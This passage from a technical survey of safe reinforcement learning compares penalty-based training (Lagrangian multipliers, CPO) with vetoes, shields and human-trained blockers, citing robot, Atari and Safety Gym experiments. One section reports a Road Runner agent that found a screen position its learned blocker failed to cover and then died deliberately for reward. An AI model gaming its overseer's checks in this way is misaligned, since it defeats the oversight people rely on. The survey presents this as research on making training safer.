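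If the penalty $n$ is infinite and the best policy's average penalty is finite, that policy stays within budget with probability one and is the best of all policies that do. Sootla and colleagues call this guarantee much stronger than a constraint on average cost or on CVaR. In practice $n$ has to be finite. They prove that the best achievable value approaches that of the infinite case as $n$ grows, but with any finite penalty, an agent will still risk exceeding the budget if the gain is large enough and the probability of exceeding it is small enough.

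Designers also can't simply make $n$ huge. On a task of balancing a double pendulum, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it again. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems, since the normal task costs lay between 0 and 1. The differences were small, but a penalty of a million, as in the example of the robot that waits or drives on, would be outside the range they tested.

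On a pendulum task, agents trained with the method stayed within budget in every test run, unlike agents trained with expected-cost methods (Lagrangian methods and CPO). Sootla and colleagues describe the result as safety with probability one. But they tested five training runs for 100 episodes each, and zero failures in 500 episodes is still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.6%.

A limit on average cost can fail even in a deterministic environment. On the double pendulum, the expected-cost methods learned to keep costs low from some starting positions and ignore them from others, yet the average over starting positions was within budget. A CVaR limit was a fair substitute for the new method on two navigation tasks but failed on a robot arm, and Sootla and colleagues conclude that such a limit can leave many runs over budget.

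Navigation was harder for their own method too. A few runs went over budget, even though the budget was as high as the average cost of an agent trained without a constraint. Tetteh and Fleming tested a version of the same idea on PointGoal1 with four combinations of budget and penalty, and none was tail-safe.

The remaining budget is of little use to an agent that must avoid a catastrophe, because it starts at zero and stays there until the catastrophe has happened. It doesn't show the agent how close the robot is to a worker. The method then reduces to a fixed penalty for failing, and the designer still has to decide how large that penalty must be. The method is better suited to harms that are tolerable a few times per run, such as scrapes.

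## What does each method guarantee while the agent is still learning?

A robot training in a working warehouse can injure someone in its first hour, and a guarantee about the policy it eventually learns does not protect people before then.

### A multiplier that learns from failures

Lagrangian training raises the penalty weight in response to cost that the agent has already caused. If the floor at zero never comes into play, the ordinary update adds up to a running sum, as *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* spells out:

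$$\lambda_t = \lambda_0 + \eta \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \left(J_C(\pi_i) - d\right).$$

Suppose the budget is zero, each failure has a cost of 1, and the multiplier starts at zero. If the algorithm updates the multiplier after every episode using the observed cost, the multiplier equals the step size times the number of failures so far. With a step size of 0.05, it reaches 10 after 200 failures.

Most implementations average the cost over a batch of episodes before each update, which slows the multiplier's growth further. With a batch of 20 episodes and a step size of 0.05, a single failure raises the average by 0.05 and the multiplier by 0.0025, so the multiplier takes 4,000 failures to reach 10. Even 10 may be far too low. In the earlier example, where a robot gains 1 by driving on and injures someone one time in a million, the multiplier had to reach a million. At the same step size, with one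 update per episode, that takes 20 million injuries. A PID controller reacts faster to the latest batch, but all of its terms are still computed from cost that has already occurred.

One response is to start the multiplier high. Achiam, Held and colleagues tried this in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), with a starting value of 1,000 on two simple tasks. The agents stayed within the cost limit, but their returns could fall substantially. Achiam and colleagues also argue that a high start isn't enough in general, because the multiplier falls while the agent behaves well, and the agent may then discover a new behaviour that needs a higher one. In one run, a simulated four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

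With a budget of zero, the multiplier never decreases, so that objection doesn't apply if the multiplier starts high enough. To choose the starting value, engineers need to know the most reward any dangerous policy could gain and the lowest probability of catastrophe under any such policy. If the gain is at most 10 and every dangerous policy injures someone at least once in 10,000 shifts, a multiplier of 100,000 is enough.

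A high initial multiplier increases the penalty for an injury, but it contains no information about which actions cause injuries. An untrained robot with a multiplier of 100,000 is as likely to drive into the first worker as one with a multiplier of zero, though it reacts more strongly afterwards. A high initial multiplier can therefore reduce the number of repeated injuries, but it can't prevent the first.

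### How often training exceeds the limit

The ADRC paper (2026) counts a violation whenever a training episode's total cost exceeds the limit of 25. This is stricter than the constraint the algorithms try to meet, which limits the average cost, so a policy that averages exactly 25 could easily exceed the limit in half its episodes. For example, on a task where a simulated car drives in circles, TRPO with a PID multiplier averaged 24.2 but still exceeded 25 in 41% of episodes.

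In the CarButton task, a simulated car has to press the right button while avoiding hazards and moving obstacles. The table gives the share of training episodes over the limit, followed by the average cost per episode, for four standard learning algorithms:

| Learning algorithm | Ordinary multiplier | PID multiplier | ADRC multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 90% / 84 | 85% / 69 | 50% / 34 |
| TRPO | 74% / 45 | 69% / 37 | 53% / 30 |
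| DDPG | 99.9% / 83 | 99% / 89 | 99% / 84 |
| TD3 | 99.97% / 87 | 99% / 84 | 99% / 76 |

The average cost exceeds 25 in all twelve cases, so these results aren't just an artifact of how violations are counted. Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) estimates how the cost drifts as the policy changes and corrects for that drift. It also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the agent's current cost and gradually falls to 25. This allows early violations by design, to avoid the large swings that follow when the multiplier corrects a large excess all at once. ADRC clearly helped with PPO, but with DDPG and TD3 nearly every training episode still exceeded the limit.

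Other tasks were much easier. A four-legged robot that had to push a box exceeded the limit in fewer than 1% of episodes with each of the three multipliers, possibly because a robot still learning to walk doesn't reach many hazards.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy during training close to the limit. It computes the multiplier from scratch at each update, so it doesn't need to accumulate failures first.

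CPO starts by running the current policy $\pi_k$ and estimating the cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$ of each action, meaning how much more future cost the action leads to than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. It does the same for reward, with an advantage $A(s,a)$. It then looks for the new policy that solves

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\pi}\quad & \mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\right] \\
\text{subject to}\quad & J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C(s,a)\right] \le d, \\
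& \bar D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta,
\end{aligned}$$

where the states come from the old policy and the actions from the new one. The last line is the trust region. It limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones.

The cost constraint is only an estimate, because the new policy will visit different states. If the robot starts turning left more often, it will spend more time in the left-hand aisles, while the data come mostly from the right-hand ones. The trust region keeps this error small by keeping the policies similar. Achiam and colleagues prove that after an exact update

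$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a trust region of 0.01, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. If cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 100. For a budget of 25, the bound therefore says nothing once $\epsilon_C$ is above about 0.054. With $\epsilon_C$ at 0.05 the slack is 70, and cutting it to 1 by shrinking the trust region alone would take a region about 4,900 times smaller. (In practice $\epsilon_C$ would shrink too, since a policy that hardly changes has almost no advantage over the old one.)

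Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would keep every policy within the budget if the first one is. It requires the worst-case estimate of cost to stay below $d$. But when the discount factor is close to 1, this allows only tiny steps, so they use the trust region instead. They say in one place that CPO guarantees the constraint is satisfied throughout training, and in another that it guarantees the constraint is nearly satisfied. The bound supports only the weaker claim. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on the method, states more carefully that CPO bounds the worst-case violation at each update.

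The practical algorithm adds further approximations, so it includes a recovery step. If the policy has gone so far over the limit that no policy in the trust region appears to meet it, CPO ignores reward and only reduces cost. In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues also added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. Simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples without touching bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot the limit during training.

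*Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) points out that CPO's guarantee needs unlimited samples, and reports that in practice CPO tends to oscillate around the limit with large overshoots. It attributes this to noisy estimates of the cost advantage and to the constraint having no effect until the policy is already close to the limit. Its method builds trust regions that contain only safe policies.

CPO has the same weakness when catastrophes are rare. If a policy injures someone in one shift out of 1,000, 98% of batches of 20 shifts contain no injury. From such a batch alone, CPO would estimate that every action has zero cost and update the policy as if there were no constraint.

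### When safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

Learning theorists ask how much total violation is unavoidable when an agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. They typically measure two totals over $K$ episodes. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy within the budget. Violation is the excess over the budget, and there are two ways to add it up:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(J_C(\pi_k) - d\right)}_{\text{signed}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\left(0,\; J_C(\pi_k) - d\right)}_{\text{positive}}.$$

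In the two-aisle warehouse, the signed and positive totals differ. Lagrangian training repeated a cycle of one shift in the narrow aisle, which went six scrapes over budget, and three in the wide aisle, each two scrapes under. The signed total is zero per cycle, but the positive total, which counts only the excess, is six per cycle, or 1,500 scrapes over 1,000 shifts.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* analyses four optimistic learning algorithms, which explore by assuming that an unfamiliar action has the lowest cost consistent with the data. In all four, total violation over $K$ episodes grows no faster than about $\sqrt{K}$, so running four times as many episodes only about doubles the bound. This bound is proved for the positive total in the two algorithms that solve a linear program before each episode, but only for the signed total, where episodes under the limit offset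 those over it, in the two Lagrangian ones. The paper left open whether a Lagrangian method could do better.

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) bounds total violation without letting episodes under the budget offset those over it. Its method begins by running a strictly safe policy, one whose expected cost is below the budget. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), Müller, Alatur and colleagues gave a Lagrangian algorithm whose regret and violation, both counted without such offsetting, grow more slowly than the number of episodes. They note that the earlier bounds guaranteed safety only for a final mixture of policies, not for the policies the agent runs while learning.

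The signed total is the wrong measure for catastrophes. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* gives the example of a self-driving car, where avoiding a collision today doesn't repair yesterday's crash. The signed total makes more sense for scrapes if the company pays for shelf repairs out of an annual budget.

### Zero violation, for those who already have a safe policy

Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), get rid of violations altogether by assuming that the agent already knows a strictly safe policy $\pi_0$ with expected cost $c_0 < d$. Their algorithm remains optimistic about reward but is pessimistic about cost. For each state and action it uses the estimate

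$$\hat c(s,a) + (1 + HS)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $\hat c$ is the average cost measured so far, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ is the number of states, $N$ counts earlier visits at the same step of an episode, and $Z$ is a logarithmic factor that depends on the desired confidence. The agent repeats $\pi_0$ until the pessimistic estimate of its cost drops below the midpoint between $c_0$ and $d$. From then on, it picks the most promising policy among those whose pessimistic cost is at most $d$. With any probability short of certainty that the designer chooses, every policy it runs is within the budget, and regret still grows only like $\sqrt{K}$.

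The first phase can be very long. Suppose a tiny warehouse has ten states, two actions, 40 steps per shift, a budget of two scrapes and a known route that causes none. The robot has to repeat that route until the uncertainty term, added up over the shift, is below 1. That takes at least $(40 \times 401)^2 Z$ shifts, or about ten billion at 99% confidence. Tighter confidence intervals would shorten the wait, but its length can't be worked out from a growth rate alone.

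Liu and colleagues prove that if a strictly safe policy exists but the agent doesn't know it, the total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts. The constant grows with the fifth power of the episode length and the cube of the number of states. The total violation is signed, so safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* proves a constant bound on the positive total, which adds up only the violations. Its algorithm spends a fixed number of episodes finding a strictly safe policy and then relies on it.

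To guarantee safety in every episode, though, that paper also requires the agent to know a strictly safe policy and its cost from the start. It cites Bernasconi and colleagues (2022), who showed that without some such assumption, no algorithm can be safe in every episode and also keep its regret growing more slowly than the number of episodes. This is true even of problems with no states, where the agent repeatedly picks one of several options. The paper describes the assumption as realistic because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint.

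In all of this work, "safe in every episode" means that the policy's expected cost is within the budget in each episode, even if the actual cost is not. Suppose the warehouse robot chooses its route independently on each of its 40 trips and takes the narrow aisle with probability one quarter. Every shift counts as safe because the expected number of scrapes is exactly two, but in about a third of shifts the robot scrapes more than twice. A budget of zero would rule out such overruns, but then no policy is strictly safe, and theorems that require a strictly safe policy no longer apply.

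### What a veto needs to know in advance

Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect veto keeps the agent in the safe set from the first step. To build one, engineers need to know about the hazards before training starts. For the drone's shield, for example, they had to know where the buildings were and how the wind could push the drone. The agent can safely learn the rest, such as the reward for a delivery, by trial and error.

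No learning algorithm could remove the need for that knowledge. Suppose a robot has never entered a particular aisle and can't rule out that the floor there is rotten. It could be in either of two warehouses that are identical except that the floor holds in one and collapses under the robot in the other. The robot makes the same observations in both until it first enters the aisle, so if it would enter with probability $p$ in the sound warehouse, it would also enter with probability $p$ in the rotten one, where entering is catastrophic. A learner that must avoid catastrophe with certainty in every environment consistent with what it knows can therefore never try an action that it doesn't already know to be safe. If it knows of no safe action, even its first action may be catastrophic.

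This argument applies to expected-cost methods as much as to vetoes, and it explains why the strongest theorems above start from a known safe policy. But partial prior knowledge can be enough. If engineers know that rotten floors always sag before they give way, the robot can test the aisle and back out. More generally, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) say in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can't infer from past experience whether a new decision is safe when safety costs follow no regular pattern.

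### Vetoes learned from experience

Some researchers accept the first catastrophe and try to prevent the next one. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, in *Assured RL* (2020), start with a veto that allows everything. The agent keeps a table $B(s,a)$, which is zero everywhere at first. After moving from $s$ to $s'$ it updates the entry to

$$B_{\text{new}}(s,a) = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if the move did damage,} \\ B_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \max_{u} B(s',u) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

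where $u$ runs over the actions available in $s'$. After a single damaging move, the agent never takes that action in that state again. If every action in $s'$ is already at minus infinity, so is the maximum, and the action that led to $s'$ goes too. This is the shield's backward computation again, except that the agent discovers the dangerous moves by making them.

One failure is enough to ban an action in a state because the requirement is almost-sure, and the failure shows that the action's probability of doing damage there isn't zero. A multiplier that starts at zero may need hundreds of failures to have the same effect. Each failure removes an action from a state permanently, so the number of failures can't exceed the number of state-action pairs. With 10,000 states and four actions in each, that limit is 40,000, which is reassuring only if each failure does little harm. A single false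 alarm from a faulty sensor also bans a safe action permanently.

Castellano and colleagues tested the learned veto in a small maze where bumping into a wall counted as damage. They compared it with standard Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, using a reward of minus infinity for hitting a wall. They simulated 1,000 agents for each method, and both methods learned the maze equally fast. The number of bumps levelled off for the agents with the learned veto but kept rising for the others, because their random exploration still chose actions they had already learned were bad.

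A dangerous action may come long before the damage. Suppose a robot can enter a stretch of ten states from which a crash is unavoidable, with two possible actions in each. The first two crashes rule out both actions in the last state. Castellano and colleagues assume that somebody can halt the robot as soon as it reaches a state with no actions left. In that case, the actions in the other nine states can be ruled out without further crashes. If nobody can halt the robot, each earlier state takes two more crashes to rule out, and only the twenty-first crash bans the action that leads into the stretch.

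In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), Shperberg, Liu and Stone assume that after each catastrophe the agent is told which action in which state was responsible. They suggest that in reality this information could come from running a simulator backwards, or from an investigation like those that follow aviation accidents. The agent records the action and state in a list, which other agents can also use, and never takes that action in that state again. Shperberg and colleagues write that agents with no prior knowledge of what is catastrophic are "sure to make mistakes", and they aim to have each mistake made only once.

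The test environment was a grid in which some squares occasionally turn to lava. About 94% of episodes had no lava, but the lava could appear in about $2 \times 10^{25}$ arrangements, and the agent couldn't apply what it learned in one arrangement to another. The reward was 10 for reaching the goal and −1,000 for stepping into lava. The agent with the list never repeated a mistake and was the only one to settle quickly on the best route. Every other method repeated at least one mistake within 200 episodes, and ordinary PPO mostly learned to stand still. Ten agents that shared a list learned the best policy about ten times faster than ten with separate lists.

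Sharing matters for a fleet because one robot's accident keeps all the others from repeating it. The first accident of each kind still happens. Lava can be arranged in so many ways that the agents would never stop making new mistakes, although common mistakes soon disappear and the rest become rarer.

### Stopping when nothing looks safe

Wachi and colleagues try to prevent the first failure too, by having the agent stop when it is unsure. Their method, MASE, needs an estimate $\mu(s,a)$ of the safety cost of each action and a margin of error $\Gamma(s,a)$. With a threshold of $b$ for the current step, the agent may take only actions for which

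$$\min\{1,\; \mu(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\} \le b.$$

The 1 is the maximum cost of a single step. If the agent reaches a state where no action passes, it makes an emergency stop and the episode ends. The agent receives a penalty of $c / \min_a \Gamma(s,a)$ for the action that brought it there, where $c$ is a positive constant. The penalty is small early on, when the margins of error are wide and many stops are false alarms, and grows as the estimates improve. If the margins are correct for every state and action at once with probability $1-\delta$, then with at least that probability the agent never breaks the constraint, even during training.

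This guarantee covers individual steps, which the regret theorems don't, but it rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that the margins of error are valid. Wachi and colleagues derive them by assuming that the safety cost has a particular mathematical form or varies smoothly, and they admit that finding valid margins is very hard in general. The second is that an emergency stop works from every state and returns the agent to its starting point. This is false for a robot that needs 2 metres to brake and has 1.5 metres left. If it were true of the warehouse robot, the robot could recover from any state, and the engineers wouldn't have to compute a safe set.

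In two Safety Gym navigation tasks with a cost limit of 20 per episode, MASE stayed within the limit in every episode of training. CPO and Lagrangian training exceeded it repeatedly, and Sauté RL occasionally. MASE ended with a lower reward than the others, which Wachi and colleagues attribute to cautious margins that cut exploration short.

The result is weaker evidence about catastrophes than it looks. Each step in these tasks has a cost of either 0 or 1, and the threshold $b$ is whatever remains of the 20. The rule allows every action, however dangerous, as long as at least 1 remains, so the veto can block an action only when the robot has nearly used up its allowance. This is a good way to limit the number of scrapes, but the experiment didn't test whether the method can prevent the first one.

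### Asking for help

After an emergency stop, a person often has to come and fix the problem, which Wachi and colleagues note can be expensive. Before acting, the robot could instead ask a mentor who knows which actions are safe. The mentor can then supply that knowledge during training, and only for situations the robot meets.

With a finite number of states, the robot can ask the mentor once about each untried action in each state and remember the answer. For 10,000 states and four actions, it asks at most 40,000 questions. A veto learned from experience has the same upper limit, but on failures rather than questions. If the mentor is always right, and approves an action only if the robot can still avoid failure afterwards, the robot has no catastrophic failures.

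A real robot hardly ever meets the same state twice, so it has to apply old answers to new situations. Suppose five numbers describe the robot's position, its speed and the position of one worker, and engineers divide each number into ten ranges. That gives 100,000 combinations, and adding a second worker gives ten million. The mentor has to be sure that an approved action is safe in every state within its combination. A blocker trained on a human's decisions, like the one Saunders and colleagues used, needs fewer answers because it generalises more freely, but it can generalise wrongly. If similar situations can differ in safety without any pattern, the robot can never stop asking, because the argument about the rotten floor applies to each situation it hasn't asked about.

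The robot must also be able to wait safely for the answer. If it is already rolling towards a worker when it asks, the answer will come too late, so the engineers still need to know in which states the robot can safely stop.

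## What happened when the two were tested side by side?

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tested a veto against a penalty on three Atari games. A person watched an untrained agent play a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours and checked every action before it took effect. When an action looked catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty for proposing the original. A neural network, the blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed. The blocker never switched off.

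Missing a catastrophe does more harm than blocking a safe action, so Saunders and colleagues set their blocker to stop anything that looked even slightly suspicious, then relaxed it just enough that the agent could learn the game. They also chose catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment, so the overseer didn't have to be good at the game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
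|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

An agent with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, it died at a rate of 0.005 per frame. The blocker reduced that rate to 0.0001, preventing about 98% of deaths, but this still comes to 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames.

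### A large penalty that didn't work

The comparison agent also began under human oversight. It then received a penalty for each catastrophic action, but nothing blocked those actions. The penalty acts as a Lagrange multiplier that stays fixed instead of being adjusted to meet a budget.

A fixed multiplier can fail because it is too low, but that doesn't explain the results in Pong and Road Runner. The penalty there was larger than the best return the agent ever achieved, by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 in Road Runner. A catastrophe could never pay for itself. (Space Invaders is a weaker test. The learning algorithm there cut every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty couldn't outweigh the points from a whole game.)

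The penalised agent caused far fewer catastrophes than the agent with no oversight, but its catastrophe rate did not seem to be heading for zero in any of the three games. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues measured how often the *blocked* agent in Pong still attempted a catastrophe, since these attempts show what it would have done without the blocker. The researchers varied whether the agent was still learning, and whether it sampled its actions from its policy or always took the most probable one.

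| Catastrophes attempted per episode | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Samples actions from its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Takes the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

While the agent was still learning, it did worse when it always took the most probable action, which suggests that random exploration was not to blame. Switching off learning reduced the attempts in both rows. This points to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. An agent that has learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen stops collecting examples of what happens there. Later updates can then make it forget the danger, and it has to cause another catastrophe to relearn it. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

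That range is also a reason for some caution about the table. Switching off learning freezes the network at one moment, and a network frozen when the probability was 0.3 would have looked much worse. Still, the explanation fits the evidence well. It suggests that a higher multiplier wouldn't have helped, because the penalty was already large enough and the network lost what it had learned from it. A veto avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the agent has retained from training.

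The blocked agents also improved faster and scored much better than the penalised ones. Part of that difference may come from the penalties, since the Road Runner scores appear to include them.

### A loophole after 16 million frames

The blocker in Pong stopped every catastrophe by agents with other network designs, by an agent that used a different learning algorithm, and by one that Saunders and colleagues had trained to enter the forbidden zone.

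Road Runner was harder because the agent could benefit from dying. If it died at the right moment, it repeated part of the first level, where it could earn more than on the second. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and the death rate stayed low for most of the run. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker apparently didn't detect the danger in that unusual position, and deaths rose almost to the level of the agent with no oversight.

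Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, the figure in the table above. If the original test had stopped after 15 million frames, the first blocker would have seemed to work fairly well. The zeros for Pong and Space Invaders likewise show only that nothing went wrong during the runs.

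### Why safer agents take longer to label

Labelling takes human time, which Saunders and colleagues estimate as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per frame, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of frames the person has to watch for each such example. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours.

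The figure of 166 is low because an untrained agent constantly heads for the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If Saunders and colleagues had started with an agent that already avoided the zone this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, they estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year. They conclude that the method as they built it wouldn't scale to harder tasks. They suggest having agents seek out catastrophes early, or calling the person only when the agent nears unfamiliar territory.

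### A safety filter against Constrained Policy Optimization

Oh and colleagues tested their theory about filters with a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In one task, the car drives to a goal inside a walled square with four pillars. In the other, it follows a circle as fast as it can without crossing the surrounding walls. Touching a pillar or crossing a wall is a violation.

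Both filters use two components learned by reinforcement learning: a fallback policy that tries to keep the car as far from danger as possible, and an estimate of how safe each state is. The value-based filter overrides the agent if the estimate is too low. The rollout-based filter simulates the fallback policy for up to 100 steps after each proposed action and requires the car to come practically to a standstill without a violation.

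The rollout-based filter can guarantee safety even though its fallback policy is only learned. It allows an action only if, in simulation, the fallback policy can then bring the car safely to a stop. If the agent's next proposed action fails this test, the filter follows the stopping plan it has already simulated. A poor fallback policy makes the filter too strict, but it doesn't cause a crash as long as the simulation matches what happens. It did match here, because the simulator was also the test environment.

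Oh and colleagues compared the filters with CPO and with plain soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm. The plain SAC agent had no cost limit, but a violation ended its episode and so cut off its rewards. They counted violations over 100,000 training steps in the goal task and 150,000 in the circle task, with five runs per method:

| | Goal task | Circle task |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | None | None |
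| Value-based filter | Some, but fewer than CPO and plain SAC | Some, but fewer than CPO and plain SAC |
| Plain SAC | Second most | Most |
| CPO | Most | Second most |

The filters didn't reduce the final return. In the goal task, both filtered agents did about as well as plain SAC. In the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter did clearly better than all the others. This may be because pushing for speed sends an unfiltered car into the walls, which wastes much of its training.

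CPO is at a disadvantage in this comparison for reasons unrelated to safety. The filtered agents used SAC, which learns repeatedly from stored experience, whereas CPO needs fresh data from its current policy for every update. CPO's networks were also smaller, with 64 units per layer instead of 256. When Oh and colleagues let CPO run until it converged, its return in the goal task caught up with the others. In the circle task, its return matched that of plain SAC but not that of the rollout-based filter. Comparing plain SAC with filtered SAC is fairer because they share a learning algorithm, and the filters reduced violations there as well.

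### The crashes nobody counted

The violation counts start when the agent begins to learn its task. By then, the fallback policy had trained for two million steps, 20 times as long as the training on the goal task and 13 times as long as the training on the circle task. Oh and colleagues don't report the number of violations during this phase. There were very probably many, since the fallback policy started untrained and had to learn by trial and error which situations it could still escape from.

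The researchers also had to choose how low the safety estimate could go before the value-based filter intervened. They ran the experiment with several thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations, 0.4 for the goal task and 0.1 for the circle task. The filter's violation total also excludes violations from the other runs.

None of this matters if the crashes happen in a simulator. A company could train a filter on simulated crashes and then use it on a real robot, provided the simulator is accurate enough. It could also reuse the filter for other tasks as long as the robot and the definition of failure stay the same, so the crashes would be needed only once. But "zero violations during training" describes only the second stage, after the filter has been trained. If both stages had to take place in a real warehouse, the robot would have had to crash there to train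 the filter.

Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem in their games, because a person was already blocking catastrophes while the blocker's training data came in.

### One safety test, used in two ways

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to changing only the method of enforcement. In simulation, its agents balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart or a small quadrotor. At each decision, the agent chooses what force to apply and how long to hold it before looking again. Longer holds reduce communication and computing but leave more time for things to go wrong.

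A simple formula predicts the tilt at the end of the hold:

$$\hat\theta = \theta + \tau\,\dot\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau^2\,\ddot\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the present tilt, $\dot\theta$ is how fast it is changing, $\tau$ is the length of the hold, and $\ddot\theta$ is the acceleration according to a simplified model. The pendulum's limit is 8.6 degrees. Suppose it leans by 4 degrees, is falling at 10 degrees per second, and would accelerate at 20 degrees per second squared. A hold of 0.2 seconds gives a predicted tilt of 6.4 degrees, which passes. A hold of 0.4 seconds gives 9.6 degrees, which fails.

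In the veto version, when a test fails, a standard controller that Haroon and colleagues computed beforehand overrides the agent. It picks the force and holds it for the shortest time allowed. In the Lagrangian version, the agent's action goes ahead, but the agent receives a penalty whose multiplier rises and falls with the number of failed tests. Both versions used deep Q-learning (DQN). The table shows averages over three training runs, each with 100 test episodes after training. A violation is a moment when the actual tilt is over the limit. "Best" is the network when its average reward per step was highest during training, and "final" is the network at the end of training.

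| Task | Enforcement | Average hold in seconds, best / final | Time in violation, best / final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Override | 0.385 / 0.343 | 0 / 0 |
| Pendulum | Lagrangian | 0.304 / 0.193 | 7.95% / 43.49% |
| Cart and pole | Override | 0.308 / 0.150 | 0 / 0 |
| Cart and pole | Lagrangian | 0.149 / 0.121 | 0% / 0.26% |
| Quadrotor | Override | 0.281 / 0.151 | 0 / 0 |
| Quadrotor | Lagrangian | 0.188 / 0.132 | 35.40% / 59.35% |

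The override version was safer and held longer in every row. Haroon and colleagues think an agent with a reliable override can commit to long holds, while one that is only penalized has to be more cautious.

The violation percentages mean different things in different tasks. The pendulum and the quadrotor can violate the limit without crashing, because their episodes end only at 60 and 30 degrees. For the pole on the cart, the limit is 12 degrees and the episode ends as soon as the pole reaches it, so even a policy that fails every time would show a tiny percentage. Haroon and colleagues report that many episodes of the final Lagrangian version ended early, although its violation percentage is only 0.26%.

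The pendulum's 43.49% average comes mostly from one bad run. The standard deviation across the three runs is 48.55, which is possible only if one run was in violation more than 95% of the time and the other two averaged less than 20%.

Haroon and colleagues say the zeros for the override are "by construction", but their mathematical result is weaker. It shows that in the simplified model, the backup controller never increases a combined measure of how far the system is from balance. They point out that this measure can fall while the tilt briefly grows, so the result doesn't prove that the tilt stays under the limit. They say the tilt stayed under the limit in all their tests.

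The Lagrangian agents also exceeded their budget, so they didn't satisfy the constrained MDP. The budget was 0.01, which presumably means that 1% of decisions could fail the test. Even at the best checkpoint, 6% failed for the pendulum and 35% for the quadrotor. Most of the policies that Tetteh and Fleming tested had also exceeded their budgets. These results show how easily training can produce a policy that exceeds its budget, but they are little evidence of how safe a policy is when it stays within budget.

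Results from a fourth task suggest that the learning algorithm was a large part of the problem. For a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions, Haroon and colleagues switched from DQN to SAC, and the override's advantage disappeared. The Lagrangian version had no violations, and its average hold at the best checkpoint was slightly longer than the override version's (0.312 seconds against 0.302). The override never had to act in the tests. The result comes from a single training run, but this is the only one of the four tasks in which both versions had a stable learner.

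### Two more comparisons

In the first drone demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone delivers a package on a grid while a second drone flies nearby. The shield treats the second drone as an opponent trying to collide with the first. The shielded and unshielded agents both learned with PPO and received a reward for delivery, a small penalty for each step and a penalty for collisions. The unshielded agent is therefore another case of training with a fixed multiplier.

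Over five runs, the shielded agent never collided with anything. The unshielded agent collided often at first but eventually learned to avoid collisions, and it ended with a similar reward. The penalty worked better here than in Pong, perhaps because the grid is much simpler, but the unshielded agent still had to collide in order to learn. The shielded agent learned much faster because avoiding the second drone was the hard part of the task, and the shield had solved that part before training began.

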